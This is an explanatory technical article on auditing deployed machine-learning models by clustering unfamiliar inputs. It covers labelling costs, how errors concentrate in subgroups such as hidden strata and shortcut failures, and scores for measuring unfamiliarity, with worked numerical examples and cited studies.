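# Validating a deployed model on clusters of unfamiliar inputs

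## What one accuracy figure hides

A machine-learning model computes an output from an input, such as a diagnosis from an X-ray or a category from a customer's message. Developers train the model on some examples whose correct answers, or labels, they already have, and test it on others. Together, these examples are the development data. Deployment begins when people start to rely on the model in ordinary work, and the inputs it then receives are the deployment data. Most of these inputs arrive without labels, because people use the model to get answers they don't already have.

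Validating a deployed model means measuring how well it does on deployment data. Tests before release cannot settle this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that most such tests take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. An auditor therefore has to collect new labels. Auditors ordinarily draw a random sample from all the deployment data, pay someone to label it and report the fraction that the model got wrong. This whole-dataset validation yields one number, while cluster-level validation yields one for each group of similar inputs. An audit needs to establish where the model is wrong in use as well as how often, and a single number shows only how often.

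### The price of a label

Rao and colleagues quote the complaint that labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The cost varies widely with the kind of input. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a comparison of ways to label hate speech in TikTok comments, human annotators cost about 8 cents a comment and a language model a tenth of a cent. For *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (2026), Fink, Bischoff and colleagues timed eight radiologists as they transferred the content of CT reports to a form with 14 fields, which took about 40 seconds and cost €0.42 a report. Specialists who outlined defects on lung scans for *On the construction of a large-scale database* took an average of three and a half minutes a study. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in systems of cooperating AI agents, estimates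 that labelling one record of such a system's work cost $9.20 for one earlier dataset and $38 for another, assuming a wage of $20 an hour.

At the radiologists' pace, labelling 100,000 reports would take about 1,100 hours and cost €42,000, while labelling 400 would take an afternoon. The auditor therefore has a labelling budget, the number of inputs they can afford to have labelled, which is usually a tiny fraction of the deployment data.

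Cheap labels do not fully solve the problem, because an auditor's labels have to be more reliable than the model under audit. Language models working alone filled in all 14 fields correctly in 85.1% of Fink and colleagues' reports, against 95.0% for the radiologists. A pipeline that applied fixed rules first, and used a language model only where the rules failed, reached 98.5%, but the same rules had supplied most of the answer key, which inflates that figure. Even a few percent of label error matters. If a labeller errs on 5% of inputs in a yes-or-no task, independently of the model, a model that is wrong 2% of the time will appear to be wrong almost 7% of the time.

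### Groups that nobody listed in advance

Developers who look beyond the single figure usually split it by attributes they have on record. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, did this for a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The model was right on 87% of 22,281 test images. Its accuracy was 88% for men and 87% for women, and ranged from 80% to 94% across all the recorded attributes they examined. They then used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups by how similar the images and the model's outputs were, without using the correct answers. Accuracy across those groups ranged from 61% to 92%. In the worst group, the model reported an enlarged heart almost every time, so it caught 98% of the real cases but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients.

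Similarity here means similarity between the inputs' representations, not their pixels. A neural network, the type of model behind most work on images and text, converts each input into a long list of numbers on the way to its output. This list is the input's representation, and inputs with related content tend to get similar lists. Two photographs of racing cars, one red in the rain and one blue in sunshine, may share hardly any pixels but still have similar representations. The representation can come from the audited model or from another network. Bissoto and colleagues took theirs from CLIP, a general model of pictures and captions that is not specialized for medicine.

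A cluster is a group of inputs that an algorithm puts together because their representations are similar. Clusters are useful because nobody has to think of them beforehand. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* used its grouping method, Domino, to examine how well a popular image classifier recognised cars. Two of the groups on which the classifier did poorly were racing cars and photographs taken from inside a car, which few people would have thought to check. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) warn in *Generalization* that the groups on which a medical model is untrustworthy may not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity at all.

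Goetz and colleagues also explain why inputs unlike the development data deserve special attention. Trust in a prediction rests on tests, and those tests covered only the kinds of input the developers had. On other kinds, a model can fail silently, meaning its performance drops a good deal and nobody notices. An unfamiliar input, called "out-of-distribution" in the literature, is one that differs from the development data by some stated measure, often a distance between representations. It need not look strange to a person. *SHRUG-FM* (2025), which describes a system for satellite imagery, gives the example of a known place altered by a disaster or a change in land use. The image may look normal, but its representation shows that the training data contained nothing like it.

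Unfamiliar inputs are worth checking, but the model may still get them right. Errors can also concentrate in familiar clusters. Bissoto and colleagues drew their training and test images from the same collection, so their 61% group is evidence that a model can do badly on a recognisable part of ordinary data.

### The overall rate as a weighted average

Suppose that every deployment input belongs to exactly one cluster. Let wₖ be the share of all inputs that fall in cluster k, and let rₖ be the cluster's error rate, the fraction of its inputs that the model gets wrong. The overall error rate R is then

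R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … = Σ wₖrₖ

If cluster k holds Nₖ of the N inputs and the model makes Eₖ errors there, then R is the sum of the Eₖ divided by N. Each term Eₖ/N equals (Nₖ/N) × (Eₖ/Nₖ), which is wₖrₖ, so R = Σₖ wₖrₖ. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, state the same identity for accuracy. It holds exactly, however good or bad the clusters are. When wₖ is small, even a large change in rₖ has little effect on R.

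In this example, a deployed model has received 100,000 inputs, of which 95,000 are familiar. A clustering algorithm has divided the other 5,000 into clusters A, B and C. The error rates below are the true ones, which the auditor does not know.

| Group | Inputs | Share of inputs (wₖ) | Error rate (rₖ) | Errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95,000 | 95% | 2% | 1,900 | 77% |
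| Cluster A | 3,000 | 3% | 4% | 120 | 5% |
| Cluster B | 1,500 | 1.5% | 10% | 150 | 6% |
| Cluster C | 500 | 0.5% | 60% | 300 | 12% |
| All | 100,000 | 100% | 2.47% | 2,470 | 100% |

The model is wrong on more than half of the inputs in cluster C, but this has little effect on the overall error rate, R, which is 2.47%. R would be 2.17% if the model got every input in C right and 2.67% if it got every one wrong, a difference of only half a percentage point. If the development data resembled the familiar inputs, the error rate before release would have been about 2%, and most people would attribute the increase to the usual difference between testing and use.

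Now suppose the auditor labels a random sample of 400 inputs, which will contain about ten errors. The standard error of the estimate of R, √(R(1−R)/400), is about 0.8 percentage points, so the margin of error is roughly 1.5 points either way, three times the largest difference C can make to R. On average, two of the 400 inputs come from C, and there is about a 13% chance (0.995^400) that none do. Even if one or two of the errors come from C, they will be mixed with eight or nine others, and nothing will mark them as related.

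Random sampling is still a sound way to estimate R. The estimate is unbiased and requires no clusters, so someone who only wants the overall rate probably needs nothing more. But even for this purpose, random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider a deployed model with unseen labels and a fixed budget. One of their test cases is a proprietary model that is wrong on 0.44% of 342,035 inputs. A random sample of 400 of those inputs would contain fewer than two errors on average, and about one such sample in six would contain none.

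If the auditor labelled fifty inputs from cluster C, they would find around thirty errors. But they can select inputs from C only if they have already identified it as a group, which is the argument for grouping inputs before labelling them.

Cases like C do occur. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using records of 60,998 hospital stays. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to one who did not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.986 overall but 0.81 among 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, who made up under 1% of the total. Nine of the 13 weak groups reported could be defined only by a combination of features, so a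 table with one row per attribute would have missed them.

The group on which a model does worst may also be the one that matters most. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a visible chest drain and 0.77 for cases without. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and four fifths of the cases in the test set had one. The overall figure therefore mostly described already-treated patients, while the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were in danger.

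Overall AUC is not a weighted average of the AUCs within each group. AUC compares pairs of inputs, and many pairs contain inputs from two different groups, so the overall AUC can be higher than the AUC within every group. AUC also summarises every possible cut-off between a positive and a negative output. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* objects that a clinic acts on only one cut-off. An error rate measured at the cut-off in use avoids both problems.

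### Error rate and share of errors

Cluster C has by far the highest error rate in the example, but most of the errors fall outside it. A cluster's share of errors, wₖrₖ/R, is the fraction of the model's mistakes that fall in it. Microsoft's tool documentation, *Assess errors in machine learning models*, shows this share beside the error rate and calls it "error coverage". C accounts for 12% of errors with 0.5% of inputs, which is 24 times its proportionate share. The familiar inputs have an error rate of only 2% but account for 77% of errors.

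A high error rate and a large share of all errors are different reasons to examine a group, and they can lead to opposite priorities. Reducing C's error rate to 2% would be a remarkable improvement, and it would remove 290 of the 2,470 errors. Lowering the rate on familiar inputs from 2% to 1.7% would remove 285. A developer who wants fewer total errors therefore has good reason to work on the familiar inputs, probably with the whole dataset. A hospital that wants to know which patients should not depend on the model needs to know about C's error rate, because the familiar inputs' 77% share of errors doesn't help identify those patients.

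Neither quantity reflects how serious an error is. In one of Bissoto and colleagues' groups, associated with men of high body-mass index, the model was 89% accurate, slightly better than its average, but it found only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Most patients in the group did not have the condition, so missing nearly everyone who did lowered accuracy only slightly. An auditor who cares about missed cases can let rₖ be the rate of missed cases, and the identity still holds if wₖ becomes the share of all patients with the condition who fall in the cluster. Which errors to measure this way depends on how the model is used. Domino's developers at Stanford AI Lab say that a self-driving car maker may not mind a classifier that fails on car interiors, but a Formula 1 broadcaster would mind one that fails on racing cars.

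The auditor first scores each deployment input for unfamiliarity and groups the unfamiliar ones into clusters, neither of which requires labels. The auditor then uses the labelling budget on chosen clusters. If one seems to have a high error rate, the auditor draws a confirmation set, which consists of freshly labelled inputs from that cluster that were not used to single it out. This check is needed because a cluster picked for its many errors may have some of them by chance. If the error rate on the fresh labels is well above the overall rate, the cluster is a failure group, and the auditor can decide whether to retrain the model, withhold its outputs on such inputs or leave it as it is.

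## Why errors gather in groups, and when they do not

Grouping inputs before labelling them is worthwhile only if the model's errors gather in some of the groups. A model treats inputs with similar representations in much the same way, so whatever makes it wrong about one will probably make it wrong about its neighbours. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, rely on this when they sort an image model's mistakes into clusters and count each cluster as a single fault. But only some of the reasons a model goes wrong apply to a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

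### Rare cases with few training examples

The oldest evidence comes from decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, and each path through them is a rule, such as "if the patient is over 60 and has a fever, answer yes". Some rules fit hundreds of training examples, while others, called small disjuncts, fit only a few. *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989) drew attention to how error-prone small disjuncts are.

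Weiss and Hirsh (2000), in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*, used 30 datasets to measure how errors gather in rules that fit few training examples. On one dataset, 435 voting records from the US Congress, the decision tree had 50 rules and an error rate of 6.9%. The rules that fitted at most four training examples accounted for 73% of the errors on test data but only 5.1% of the correct answers.

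Weiss and Hirsh defined error concentration to compare datasets. They go through a tree's rules from smallest to largest and plot the running share of all errors against the running share of all correct answers. If rule size made no difference, the curve would follow the diagonal. Error concentration is the area between the curve and the diagonal, as a percentage of the area above the diagonal. It is 100 if all the errors come from the smallest rules and those rules get nothing right, 0 if the errors are spread evenly, and negative if larger rules have higher error rates.

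The average over the 30 datasets was 47.1, with a range of 4.0 to 87.4. Pruning, a routine step that removes poorly supported rules, lowered the average to 33.5. The last column of the table comes from a longer study by Weiss, *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*. Its values would be 50% if errors were spread evenly.

| Dataset | Error rate | Error concentration | Share of correct answers in the smallest rules that hold half the errors |
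|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames (kr-vs-kp) | 0.3% | 87.4 | 1.1% |
| Congressional votes (vote) | 6.9% | 84.8 | 1.9% |
| Census incomes (adult) | 16.3% | 42.4 | 21.8% |
| market2 | 46.3% | 4.0 | 45.5% |

Weiss also found that concentration was above 50 for every tree with an error rate under 12%. On 27 of the 30 datasets, concentration was also higher with more training data. This is probably because common cases are easy to learn from plentiful examples, so most of the remaining errors are on rare ones. The finding is encouraging for audits, because deployed models are usually fairly accurate. However, trees built on small tables of data are weak evidence about neural networks, which contain no such rules to count.

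*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes a similar idea in terms of the data, so it can apply to any model. In this long-tail theory, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and the many others, which form the long tail, are rare. A model may be unable to predict accurately on a subpopulation until its training data include at least one example from it.

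If a subgroup makes up a fraction p of all inputs, a randomly drawn training example falls outside it with probability 1 − p, and all n examples do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, this is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one example, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, is also about 37%, so the training data will contain at most one example of the subgroup roughly three times in four. A single subgroup of this size hardly matters, but a thousand of them would make up 10% of all inputs. About 368 of those would be missing from the training data, and they would account for 3.7% of deployment inputs.

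Feldman's main result is that, to get close to the lowest achievable error, a learning algorithm has to memorize the labels of training examples that are the only ones of their kind. Such an example may come from a subgroup that will appear again in use, or it may be an outlier that will not, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. In a numerical example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. A model that fails to fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the optimum.

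*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites experiments on both images and text as support, but describes it as unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. Feldman also says that the subpopulations depend on the model's representation and so need not match any category a person would name, which is a good argument for clustering on representations.

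The same arithmetic also limits what clustering can do. A subgroup with p = 1/10,000 supplies only about ten of 100,000 deployment inputs, too few for an auditor to estimate its error rate with any precision. Cluster C, in the example above, is larger, with 0.5% of inputs. If 10,000 development examples had come at random from the same source, the chance that none belonged to C would be 0.995^10,000, which is less than one in 10²¹. When an auditor finds a cluster that large with nothing like it in the development data, either the developers collected their data selectively or the use of the model has changed.

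Recent models still tend to do worse on rare cases, though not always. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how well six teams' models recognised 30 findings on chest X-rays. Every team had a lower average precision on rare findings (0.1% to 1% of cases) than on common ones (over 10%). The runner-up's score fell from 0.736 to 0.455, and to 0.328 on even rarer findings. The winner's fell from 0.734 to 0.468 but then rose to 0.826 on the rarest group. Part of the general decline comes from the measure, because a model that ranked the images at random would have an average precision about equal to the finding's frequency, so rare findings start from a lower base.

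Results for language models are also mixed. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark of word knowledge, accuracy drops sharply from the most frequent words to the rarest, but stays well above chance even for words that occurred once in training. *BCL* (2026), which presents a method for extracting information from text, reports a gap of only one or two points, on a 100-point scale, between names that were frequent in the task's training data and those that were rare. *BCL* attributes this small gap to its method. Another possible explanation is that many of the "rare" names had already appeared in the enormous body of text used to train the two language models initially. An auditor who compares deployment data with data from only the last stage of a model's training could mistake such inputs for unfamiliar ones.

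### Different kinds of case under one label

A person who labels an X-ray "fracture" usually doesn't record whether the break is obvious or barely visible. Training then rewards the model for getting fractures right on average, which it can do while missing most fractures of one kind. This is the hidden stratification that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues demonstrated with collapsed lungs. They also examined a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 that caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which occur at the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases and, by these rates, nearly 60% of the misses.

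A group's rarity did not always explain a model's errors on it. Another model sorted X-rays of arms and legs into normal and abnormal. Only 11% of the abnormal images showed metal hardware, yet the model did better on these than on average (an AUC of 0.98 against 0.91) because a metal plate is easy to see. It did worst, at 0.76, on degenerative joint disease, which was the largest group at 43%. The signs of this disease are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of such cases as abnormal.

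Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden groups by applying k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, to the models' representations. This worked well on the collapsed-lung images, where chest drains appeared in 84% of the images in a low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error cluster. It mostly failed on the arm and leg images, where hardware was about as common in the high-error cluster (29%) as in the low-error one (26%). Clustering can therefore miss a hidden subclass with a very high error rate if the representation does not separate that subclass from the rest.

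*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training pushes deep networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how a machine acquired the image. If that variation causes the errors, the representation may contain little information about it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that hospital records are not a reliable fallback either.

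### A shortcut that fails for a whole group

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the model can ignore noses and whiskers. It will then classify a white dog as a cat with high confidence, and repeat the error on other white dogs. Colour is a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in the development data without being what makes the label correct. A chest drain is another, since a model meant to detect collapsed lungs can learn to recognise the drain instead.

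Clustering works best when a model has learned a shortcut, because a single cause then makes it wrong about almost every member of a recognisable group, and its confidence does not reveal the errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues built such a model from 25,000 pictures by leaving only black dogs and non-black cats in the training half. They then sorted the pictures it confidently labelled "cat" into groups, including one of white chihuahuas, one of brown dogs and one of white cats. Few of the errors were in the white cat group, because most of its pictures did show cats.

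Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that the features used for grouping distinguish the inputs on which the model fails, even though the model did not use that distinction. The assumption fails if, for example, the auditor groups pictures by the model's own representation and that representation records little except colour. White dogs will then be grouped with white cats, and they will not even look unfamiliar, because the development data contained many white animals. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the more general objection that features learned only from familiar data may fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A representation from another network, trained on a much wider range of pictures, would probably separate the dogs from the cats.

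### A changed relation between input and answer

The correct answer for an input can change while the input stays the same. If a company moves some of its customers from 30-day to 60-day payment terms, a model trained on old orders will be wrong about those customers, although nothing about their orders looks new. The errors gather in a cluster if the change affects a recognisable group, and spread over all the data if it affects everyone. A measure of unfamiliarity will not help in either case, because it depends on the inputs alone. The auditor can discover the change only by labelling familiar inputs, and labelling a random sample of all the deployment data is a sensible way to do that.

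Clean tests of this cause are hard to find. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) comes closest, with eight prediction tasks on supply-chain records. The models were trained on records from before February 2020 and tested on records from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each model gave a set of possible answers that was supposed to contain the correct one 90% of the time. The fraction of sets that did so fell by 0.1 percentage points on the least affected task and by 77.1 points on the worst. Standard statistical tests detected a change in the data for all eight tasks, but their results had almost no relation to the size of the drop. Models that relied heavily on a single feature generally had larger drops.

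Lee compares tasks, not clusters, and the pandemic changed the inputs as well as the answers. Some tasks, for instance, depended on transaction numbers, and hardly any of the numbers in the later records had occurred before. Still, the study shows that evidence of change in the inputs can be just as strong when a model works well as when its performance has collapsed.

### Measuring how concentrated the errors are

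The simplest measure, used earlier, compares a cluster's share of errors with its share of inputs, and it also works for groups of clusters. Clusters C and B together have 18% of the errors and 2% of the inputs, and adding A brings these shares to 23% and 5%. But these figures come from true error rates. An auditor with a few hundred labels who sorts clusters by their observed errors will see concentration even where there is none. If ten errors fall at random among 20 equal clusters, an average of about 12 clusters will contain no errors. Weiss and Hirsh avoided this problem by ordering rules by the number of training examples, which they knew before they saw any test errors.

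Lakkaraju and colleagues used entropy instead. If qₖ is the share of all errors that falls in cluster k, the entropy is

H = −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ

The entropy H is 0 if one cluster contains every error and log₂ K if the errors are spread evenly over K clusters, so a lower value means the errors are more concentrated. To account for chance and differences in cluster size, Lakkaraju and colleagues also computed H after randomly shuffling the inputs among groups of the same sizes. H was 32–37% lower for their clusters than for the random groups on all four of their datasets.

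Entropy is logarithmic, so a 35% reduction is hard to interpret directly. Suppose there are 16 clusters of equal size. Errors spread evenly across them have an entropy of 4 bits. A 35% reduction leaves 2.6 bits, and 2^2.6 is about 6, so the errors are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly across only six clusters. An auditor who already knew which six to sample would find errors at about 2.7 times the average rate. The auditor would need usefully fewer labels, but the gain is modest compared with cluster C, where the ratio is 24.

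The conditions were also favourable. Lakkaraju and colleagues counted only confident errors in which the model had predicted one particular class. In three of the four datasets, they created the blind spot by removing groups from the training data. The fourth, in which a model trained on electronics reviews judged book reviews, is closer to ordinary deployment, and its entropy reduction was in the same range.

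Entropy can be badly misleading when clusters differ in size. Across the familiar inputs and clusters A, B and C, the example's errors have an entropy of 1.12 bits. Errors scattered at random would nearly all fall among the familiar inputs, giving an entropy of 0.35 bits. By this measure the errors are less concentrated than random ones, even though the model is wrong on 60% of C. The entropy rises because errors in small clusters spread the total more widely. Comparing shares is safer for an auditor whose clusters range from a few hundred inputs to tens of thousands.

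### Errors that clustering does not explain

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. When Weiss and Hirsh replaced training labels with random ones, the errors of the resulting trees tended to become less concentrated. Random mistakes in the auditor's own labels similarly shrink the differences between measured error rates. With 5% label error, as in the earlier calculation, the true ratio of 30 to 1 between C's error rate and that of the familiar inputs is measured as less than 9 to 1, and a milder failure group could go undetected.

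Label mistakes that follow a pattern do gather, as they did for degenerative joint disease. Clustering would help there mainly by leading the auditor to the faulty labels. Somebody has to look at the inputs to tell faulty labels from rare but valid cases, because the model gives little help. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare subpopulations.

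Experts may not agree on how to read an image. When two radiologists checked 159 candidate images for Dong and colleagues' challenge, they gave conflicting readings of 53. If ambiguous images like these form a cluster, its measured error rate may be high, and retraining will not reduce it much because there is no settled answer to learn. Clustering will not find these images if they are scattered.

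Other errors occur close to the boundary between two answers, such as a review that is half praise and half complaint. The boundary runs through many clusters, and only a few inputs in each lie near it, so each cluster's error rate rises slightly and none stands out. The model's confidence is a better guide to these errors than cluster membership, since it tends to be low near the boundary. Lakkaraju and colleagues left low-confidence errors out of their search, and other methods already exist for selecting inputs the model is uncertain about. If most of a model's errors are of this kind, an auditor gains little from clusters, and retraining on the whole dataset is the more natural remedy.

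Finally, a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs on 56 models. The methods could distinguish unfamiliar inputs even from familiar ones that the model got wrong, so they are not simply detecting errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how a model can fail on some kinds of input it is meant to handle. For example, developers may choose the training settings that give the best overall score, and the model may still fail to learn one traffic sign.

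Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning*, measured how often rare episodes were also hard for a model that plans walking routes from street video. They scored 287,820 short episodes for the rarity of what was in view and how the walker moved. Separately, they marked as hard the 4.9% of episodes in which the planned route was furthest from the real one. Of the rare episodes, 14.5% were hard, about three times the overall rate, so rarity was a useful clue, but most rare episodes were not hard. Only 24% of the hard episodes were rare, so an auditor who labelled only rare episodes would have missed about three quarters of the hard ones.

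## Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

An auditor gives each input an unfamiliarity score, which is higher the less the input resembles the development data. The auditor then picks a threshold and clusters the inputs that score above it. Several such scores exist, and they require different kinds of access to the model and its data. They also measure different things, so an input can rank high on one and low on another.

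### Distance to the nearest development examples

The most direct score is the distance between an input's representation and the closest representations in the development data. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, use a common version that first divides every representation by its own length, so that only its direction counts. If z is the result for a new input and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest result among the development examples, the score is

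s = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. With k = 1, a single corrupted development example can make all the inputs around it look familiar. A larger k reduces this risk, but then any group with fewer than k development examples will look unfamiliar, even if the model has learned it well.

The auditor needs the representations of the development data, but not the original images or records, and has to run the same network on every deployment input. The score can be no better than the representation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, whose representations of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats. A distance score ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random picture from the known classes only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

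### Distance from the centre of a class

Mahalanobis distance compares an input with a summary of each class instead of with individual examples. The summary of class c is its average representation, μ_c, together with a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number in the representation varies and how the numbers vary together. If φ(x) is the representation of input x, the score is the squared distance to the closest class:

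s(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Σ⁻¹ makes the distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose a class is centred at (0, 0), with standard deviations of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and no correlation. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally far from the centre, but the first scores 4²/4² = 1 and the second scores 4²/1² = 16.

An auditor who has the averages and the covariance matrix doesn't need the development data. The standard version of the score requires class labels for those data. Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed that requirement in *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* by replacing the classes with clusters of development examples, which also makes the score usable for models that predict a number, such as a patient's age. They tested it on X-rays whose brightness they had changed. The AUC, here the probability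 that an altered image scores higher than an unaltered one, was 0.56 when they multiplied the brightness by 1.2, 0.81 when they doubled it, and 0.98 when they multiplied it by five. A score of this kind can therefore miss a mild change in the data almost completely.

Long representations make unfamiliarity harder to measure, as *Is it all a cluster game?* (Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues, 2022) points out. The covariance matrix for a representation of 256 numbers has 32,896 distinct entries to estimate from the development data. Many of the 256 directions may also be irrelevant to whatever makes an input unfamiliar. When *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* kept only the most useful directions for four image networks, the AUC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made other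 kinds harder to detect, and choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, so an auditor who doesn't yet know what is unfamiliar can't choose them this way.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. If x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, the score is the reconstruction error:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

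An autoencoder trained on the development data learns regularities that help it rebuild similar inputs, so it usually makes larger errors when rebuilding inputs that lack them. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) recommend using this reconstruction error to score medical records, partly to protect privacy. The developers can train the autoencoder once and share it with other hospitals, which can then score their own patients without seeing the original records. The paper also advises training the autoencoder on development data not used to train the predictive model.

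The autoencoder may learn the regularities poorly if the development examples are few or very mixed. Its training also does not force it to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. For instance, it may easily rebuild a nearly blank image even if the development data contained nothing like it. Similarly, other generative models, which estimate how probable an input is, sometimes assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

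### A classifier that separates the two datasets

The auditor can also mark every development example 0 and every deployment input 1, and train a second classifier to tell them apart. Its output g(x), the estimated probability that x came from deployment, serves as the score. If the two datasets are the same size, the odds

g(x) / (1 − g(x))

estimate how many times more common inputs like x are in deployment than in development. This membership classifier requires no access to the audited model, but it does require both datasets at once, and the auditor has to retrain it for each new batch of deployment data.

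For this purpose, medical researchers often use logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between the datasets. In a simulation by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, this method sometimes rated points far from the development data as more similar to it than points close to it. A more flexible classifier would avoid this error, but any membership classifier measures how an input's frequency differs between the datasets, not how rare the input is. If a kind of input makes up 0.01% of both datasets, its odds are 1 and it will look ordinary, even though the model may have learned from only one example. Conversely, if a hospital's new scanner adds a small mark to each image, the classifier can separate the datasets by the mark alone and rate every deployment image as unfamiliar.

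### Distance-based surprise

None of the scores so far takes account of the model's answer. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed one that does. Let t be the nearest training example that the model assigns to the same class as x. Let a be the distance from x to t, and let b be the distance from t to the nearest training example in any other class. The surprise of x is

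s(x) = a / b

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, so each input is a point on a plane. Class 1 has training examples at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4), and class 2 has examples at (8, 0) and (8, 4). The model assigns three new inputs to class 1.

| New input | Distance to nearest example of any class | Nearest class 1 example (t) | a | b | Surprise (a/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2.0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
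| (0, 10) | 6.0 | (0, 4) | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| (6, 3) | 2.2 | (2, 0) | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |

For the input at (6, 3), the nearest class 1 example is (2, 0), which is √(4² + 3²) = 5 away. The nearest class 2 example to (2, 0) is (8, 0), which is 6 away, so the surprise is 5/6. The input's nearest example overall is (8, 4), which belongs to class 2, while the model predicted class 1. This mismatch is a good reason to suspect the prediction. Plain distance to the nearest example ignores class, so by that measure the input is almost as familiar as the one at (4, 0). The input at (0, 10) is far from every example, and both scores are high.

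Surprise works only for models that choose between classes. A model that predicts a steering angle has no other class from which to measure b. Kim and colleagues also note that an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign submitted to a classifier of animals. Testers who invent inputs therefore have a reason to set an upper limit on surprise, but auditors have less reason to do so, since the model still answers irrelevant inputs that turn up in deployment.

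*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) lists other weaknesses. Each layer of a network has its own representation, and choosing the wrong layer can lower the AUC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.99 to 0.82. Retraining the same network can also change the scores a good deal, because training involves random choices. Finally, scoring requires the distance from each new input to each training example, so 100,000 deployment inputs and 50,000 training examples mean calculating five billion distances. The paper's faster code cut the running time by up to 97%.

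### Setting a threshold

Auditors usually score the development examples and set the threshold at a percentile of those scores, such as the 99th, which leaves 1% of the examples above it. When the score is a distance, each example has to be left out of its own comparison, because its distance to itself is zero. For a score that involves training, such as reconstruction error, it is safer to use examples held back from that training, because the examples trained on will score too low. The percentile then gives the expected share of ordinary inputs that will be flagged. Rainey and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile, and their four networks flagged between 1.3% and 1.6% of new images from the same source.

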